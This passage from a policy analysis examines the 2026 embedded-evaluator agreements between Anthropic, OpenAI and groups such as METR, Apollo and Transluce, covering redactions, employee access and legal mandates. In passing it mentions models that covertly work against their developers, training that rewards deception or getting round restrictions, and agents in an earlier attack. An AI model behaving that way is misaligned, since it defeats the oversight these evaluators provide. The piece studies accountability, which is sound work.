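The companies could also redact or anonymise any non-public information about themselves. METR pointed out a redaction only if it judged the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions about risk. It acknowledged that the companies had removed some interesting supporting details without any note in the text.

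METR was unusually frank about how it made these judgements. It wrote that its work "relies on developing and maintaining strong working relationships with companies", and that this had influenced the pilot's design, including the silent exit. It also set a fairly high bar for contesting redactions. It sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant, and it tried not to invite comparisons between the companies. METR still stands by its conclusions.

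Dropping a weak and marginal claim is ordinary editing, but an evaluator that depends on a company's goodwill may be quicker to drop claims that make the company look bad. The lack of comparisons between companies probably harms the public more. The companies that the first facial analysis audit named improved sharply afterward, and a company has less to fear from a poor result if it knows no one will rank it against its rivals.

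### The promises of September 2026

After the July attack, both companies promised evaluators much more access and independence. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company in an essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier", to hosting embedded evaluators. He said they should have the right to publish key findings "without editorial control". OpenAI said days later that its assessors should have "editorial independence", and on 12 September its chief executive, Sam Altman, promised them "employee-like access".

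Both companies also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) describes as a pledge to partner with independent external auditors or evaluators. The pledge does not specify how much the evaluators will be allowed to see.

Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that OpenAI set out more detailed principles on 22 September. It wanted outside assessors to examine its "safety cases", structured arguments that the company adequately manages the risks of a particular activity. The assessors would check whether the evidence is sound, whether staff kept to the conditions in the safety case, and whether training rewards deception. But AI companies would get time to fix problems before assessors published their findings, and could request redactions.

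Delaying publication makes sense for a security flaw that criminals could exploit. It is harder to justify for a finding about the company's conduct, such as staff skipping a safety check, because publishing it puts nobody at risk. The company could use the delay to fix the fault and announce the improvement before the evaluators publish.

The companies privately sought more control than the September promises suggested. On 13 October, Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026) reported, citing two people familiar with the talks, that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish. The companies feared that evaluators would take trade secrets to rivals. They discussed having employees watch the evaluators work and barring people embedded at one company from working at another at the same time.

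This is a reasonable fear, since METR now works with both companies. But another person told Reuters that to judge a model's risk, an evaluator may need information that the company considers crucial intellectual property. For example, a new training method might be both valuable to a competitor and the reason a model has learned to deceive people.

### What the agreements allow

Anthropic announced its agreement with METR on 15 October, and OpenAI announced four agreements on 16 November:

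| Company and evaluator | Staff and length | What the evaluator examines | What it can see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic and METR | Six people, starting in October | Anthropic's risks, incidents and safety practices | Internal tools, at roughly the level of Anthropic's own risk-assessment teams |
| OpenAI and Apollo | Six people for four months | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether anyone would detect it | Selected models and checkpoints, training data, test results and records of flagged behaviour |
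| OpenAI and Transluce | Staff whom OpenAI approves, for six weeks from early December | How well OpenAI's own tests detect deception, manipulation and cheating | A handful of models, selected tests, transcripts and safety-case documents |
| OpenAI and METR | The first of two planned assessments | Misbehaviour during OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run | Checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records from that run |
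| OpenAI and Goodfire | A team of interpretability researchers | Problems that arise while a model is training | Model internals |

(A checkpoint is a saved copy of a model partway through training. In reinforcement learning, a model learns from rewards for its answers or actions. Interpretability researchers study what happens inside a model.)

Three of the evaluators have to inform the public as well as the company. Goodfire's main audience is OpenAI's own researchers, although it will also publish what it learns. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) thinks this looks a lot like contract work, and cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. Goodfire may help OpenAI make its models safer, but it isn't holding the company to account.

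The evaluators' rights to publish also differ. The best-documented agreements compare as follows:

| | Anthropic and METR | OpenAI and Apollo | OpenAI and Transluce |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the company can redact | Narrow categories agreed in advance, such as customer data, legal advice and details of model architecture | Confidential information, including evidence for a conclusion, but not a finding just because it is unfavourable | Intellectual property and other non-public information |
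| Other limits on publication | No veto for the company | Limits on using what employees say | No results about models that only OpenAI's staff use |
| Conversations with employees | Anthropic encourages staff to share information as they would with colleagues | Apollo can talk freely only with employees OpenAI has approved | Not mentioned in the published terms |
| Right to describe the limits | METR can describe the redactions and say whether it thinks them justified | Apollo can explain how redactions affect its conclusions and which questions it could not assess | Transluce can report which requests OpenAI refused and how this affected its conclusions |

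*Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026) describes terms at Anthropic that are more generous than OpenAI's: METR's staff have company laptops and desks, and Anthropic gave up the right to block their reports. In *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026), Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, cautions that expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access.

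Transluce, a non-profit research lab, wrote in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its access is not comparable to an OpenAI employee's. Transluce takes no payment, though OpenAI covers the computing costs. It can ask for more access during the pilot, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. The two have agreed to plan a fuller assessment in early 2027.

The ban on publishing results about internal-only models may be the most important limit in Transluce's agreement. Most of the agents in the July attack ran on such a model. If Transluce found a similar danger in another internal-only model, it could describe the danger in its unredacted report to the OpenAI Foundation board's Safety and Security Committee, but it could not tell the public. The committee also hears disputes over access and redactions. OpenAI calls the committee independent, but it is still part of OpenAI's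 own organisation.

### Talking to employees

Documents seldom show why staff ignored a warning or who pushed for an early release, so evaluators need to talk to employees. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that if an employee who is not on the approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo must bring in OpenAI before any substantive conversation. An employee with a complaint about a manager is unlikely to speak up under this rule.

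Apollo also can't publish information from a conversation with an employee unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that training rewarded a model for getting round its restrictions. If Apollo has the training records, it can look for evidence and publish what it finds. If the evidence is in records it can't see, it has to ask OpenAI to confirm the engineer's account. If OpenAI declines, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how that limits the conclusions, but it can't repeat what the engineer said.

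There is a good argument for part of this rule. An employee may be mistaken or repeating a rumour, so a published claim should rest on more than one person's word. But journalists and auditors usually look for a second source, which doesn't have to be the company they are investigating.

Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of OpenAI's four evaluators seemed able to talk to employees. None of the four can read the internal Slack messages in which staff discuss their work. Von Arx said employees help evaluators find their blind spots.

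OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that it expects to deepen these relationships over time, and that evaluators can ask to speak to employees who are not on the list. Mowshowitz welcomed the programme because OpenAI had started it voluntarily, but concluded that it did not meet Altman's September promise. That seems right, because the evaluators need permission to speak to most employees and can't read their messages, and very few employees work under such restrictions.

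### Who counts as independent

Anthropic says evaluators should not hold equity in the company they examine or depend on it financially or operationally. METR and Transluce are non-profits. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and with Accenture, a consulting company that helps businesses and governments adopt AI.

Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that the two companies each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years to build capacity for this work. That would pay for far more staff and computing power than a small non-profit can afford. But Accenture's main business benefits when its clients trust AI enough to buy it, and a partnership this large gives it a reason to stay on good terms with Anthropic. The accounting firms that audit platforms under the Digital Services Act face a similar conflict. Anthropic acknowledges that there is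 no settled system for funding independent evaluation.

If the companies bar evaluators from working at two of them at once, a small organisation such as METR would need a separate team for each. Larger firms could manage this more easily, so the ban, which protects trade secrets, might also shift the work from non-profits to consultancies.

### What Anthropic removed from METR's first report

METR published its first high-access report on Anthropic on 5 November. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how much AI is speeding up the company's own research. This matters because a company whose models do most of its research might improve them faster than anyone can check them. NPR reports that the findings prompted concern in the field and calls for new regulation.

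METR could freely publish its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could help other AI developers move faster. Readers therefore can't check much of the reasoning behind METR's conclusions. That is a serious loss because METR says much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at METR and Anthropic were very uncertain about it.

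Because METR had the right to describe the redactions, readers of its November report can at least see how much they have to take on trust. METR stated at the top that most of the key evidence was missing, and included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. In the pilot earlier that year, it had noted redactions only in exceptional cases.

The redaction right in this report also looks much broader than the one Anthropic had announced three weeks earlier. Anthropic had described narrow categories set in advance, but METR says that for this assessment the company could redact "any non-public information". The assessment may have had separate terms, in which case the narrower right has not yet been tested publicly on findings this sensitive.

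### Apollo's dispute with OpenAI

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) set out four questions on 16 November:

1. Does training give models an incentive to subvert their developers' controls?
2. Can tests provoke them into doing so?
3. Have they tried it while working inside the company?
4. Would their written reasoning reveal it?

Less than three weeks later, Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, said on social media that OpenAI had interpreted the full scope of the assessment as "one part of one model's training". Mark Chen, OpenAI's head of research, called this a "mischaracterization of the initial access we were intending on giving Apollo". He said OpenAI was disappointed at an attempt to influence its decisions while talks continued. *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (Faisal, 2026) quotes both statements.

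The two accounts only partly conflict. Chen disputed Meinke's description of the "initial" access, a word that leaves room for OpenAI to offer more later, but did not say in the quoted reply what that access includes. In its November announcement, OpenAI had promised "selected" models and checkpoints, in the plural, along with training data, test results and monitoring records for the first stage. If Apollo got access to only one part of one model's training, it could address some of its first question and little or nothing of the other three.

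Nightingale similarly argued in a memo that the access was insufficient to assess the claims in Apollo's remit and less than OpenAI had announced. Von Arx's group was also one of the main critics of the programme in NPR's November coverage, so this is not a new outside opinion. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reports that Apollo had earlier said the pilot's terms fell short of its standards for a credible embedded evaluation.

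Apollo had insisted on the right to explain the conditions and limits of its work in public, which it calls "meta-transparency". If it hadn't, OpenAI might have been able to narrow the assessment privately, and readers would have learned of it months later, if at all. But Chen's response also shows that using this right is risky, because Apollo had just annoyed the people at OpenAI whose agreement it still needs to get more access.

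The talks were still going on as of 5 December. Apollo could refuse to continue, but it would lose whatever access it has, and OpenAI could invite someone else.

### How far the bank comparison holds

Сизов reports that Anthropic compared its arrangement with banking, where regulators station resident examiners inside the largest banks. The comparison fits the daily work, since both kinds of examiner work on site, see confidential records and learn over a long period how the organisation runs.

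Anthropic and OpenAI chose their evaluators, and OpenAI also approves the individual members of Transluce's team. In the United States, by contrast, a federal regulator, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, picks the examiners for national banks and pays them from fees it charges the banks it supervises. A bank can't turn the examiners away or replace them with a friendlier team.

Bank examiners can also compel evidence. US law allows them to examine all of a national bank's affairs and to question its officers under oath. METR relies on Anthropic's staff being willing to talk, and Apollo has to negotiate over which records it sees.

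When bank examiners find a serious problem, the regulator can order the bank to correct it, and can fine the bank or remove its managers if it does not comply. METR can publish a report on a problem it finds, subject to redactions, but relies on the company, its customers or a government to act.

The evaluators have one advantage over bank examiners in that METR's reports are public, even with parts missing. Reports on individual banks are normally confidential, so the public may not learn of a weakness until the bank is in trouble.

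Legal powers don't stop examiners from getting too close to the people they examine, either. In 2009 the Federal Reserve Bank of New York commissioned a review of its supervision from Columbia University professor David Beim, who found that its staff were too deferential to the banks. METR's account of its pilot describes a similar pressure, but a bank examiner's legal powers protect their access if they resist it.

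### Government institutes

The UK's AI Security Institute is a government body, but unlike a bank examiner, it tests companies' models by agreement and has no statutory power to demand them. Such agreements can leave it little time for testing. Charnock and colleagues give the example of Claude Sonnet 4.5, which the institute and Apollo had for less than a week. The institute's American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, also relies on voluntary agreements with developers.

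A government institute still has some advantages over a non-profit, though none of them gives it a right to enter a company's offices. It doesn't have to raise money from donors, it can draw on classified information about threats, and a company may be more reluctant to refuse a government.

Faisal reports that OpenAI has resisted publicly led oversight, arguing that the US government lacks the expertise and capacity to evaluate the most advanced models and that outside organisations such as Apollo can do the job. The government may lack both today, but people learn to evaluate these models largely by working with them, so a government that can't demand access will find it hard to build the expertise. The dispute with Apollo weakens the claim that outside organisations can do the job, because it suggests that they also lack access.

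### Assurance levels

A reader can't tell from the words "independent assessment" whether the assessors had a few days with a finished model or four months with its training records. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, published in January 2026, Brundage and colleagues proposed four "AI Assurance Levels" to make such differences clear.

In a level 1 audit, the auditor examines a particular system for a limited time and trusts much of the information the company supplies. At each higher level, the auditor gets deeper access and relies less on the company's word. Level 4 is continuous verification that should work even if the company tries to deceive the auditor. Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 as a starting point for frontier AI in general and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers.

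By this scale, Transluce's six weeks with selected tests look like level 1. METR's work at Anthropic goes further, because it covers the company's practices as well as its models and has no announced end date. None of the agreements comes close to level 4, which would require evaluators to have ways to discover that a company had withheld something, such as the random check that exposed the gaps in OpenAI's transcripts of the July attack. An evaluator who sees only selected records can run that check only if the company also supplies a complete list to sample from.

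Transluce will describe its working conditions using AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum. If every evaluator did the same, readers could compare the conditions behind different reports, though this wouldn't require companies to improve those conditions.

### Legal mandates for AI audits

Reuters reported in October that, without agreed standards and legislation, some experts expected AI companies to dictate how outsiders examine their systems. In 2024, Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a California bill that would have required developers of the largest models to hire an outside auditor every year from 2026. SB 53, which became law instead, has no such requirement. It requires large developers to publish the extent to which outside evaluators took part in their assessments of catastrophic risk, so a developer can comply by reporting that none did.

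According to Constantin, Altman has called for a federal framework based on safety cases. Such a law could make outside checks compulsory, but its effect would depend on who chose the assessors and whether a regulator could act on their findings. A law that only required every developer to hire an assessor would repeat New York's arrangement for software used in recruitment.

The European Union has gone furthest. Its AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them and reduce serious risks. A voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI and Anthropic have signed, adds that independent outside evaluators should normally take part. A developer can proceed without them if its model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if the developer looks for a qualified evaluator and cannot find one.

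The Act also gives the European Commission powers that the embedded evaluators lack. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce the rules on these models. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and request access to the model and its source code. If a developer refuses, the Commission can fine it up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

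These experts would resemble bank examiners more than METR or Apollo do, because a public authority would appoint them and could punish a company for refusing them. But they would come for a particular evaluation rather than work in the company all year. The Act mainly covers models that a company has put on the EU market, so it may not apply to an unreleased model like the one behind the July attack.
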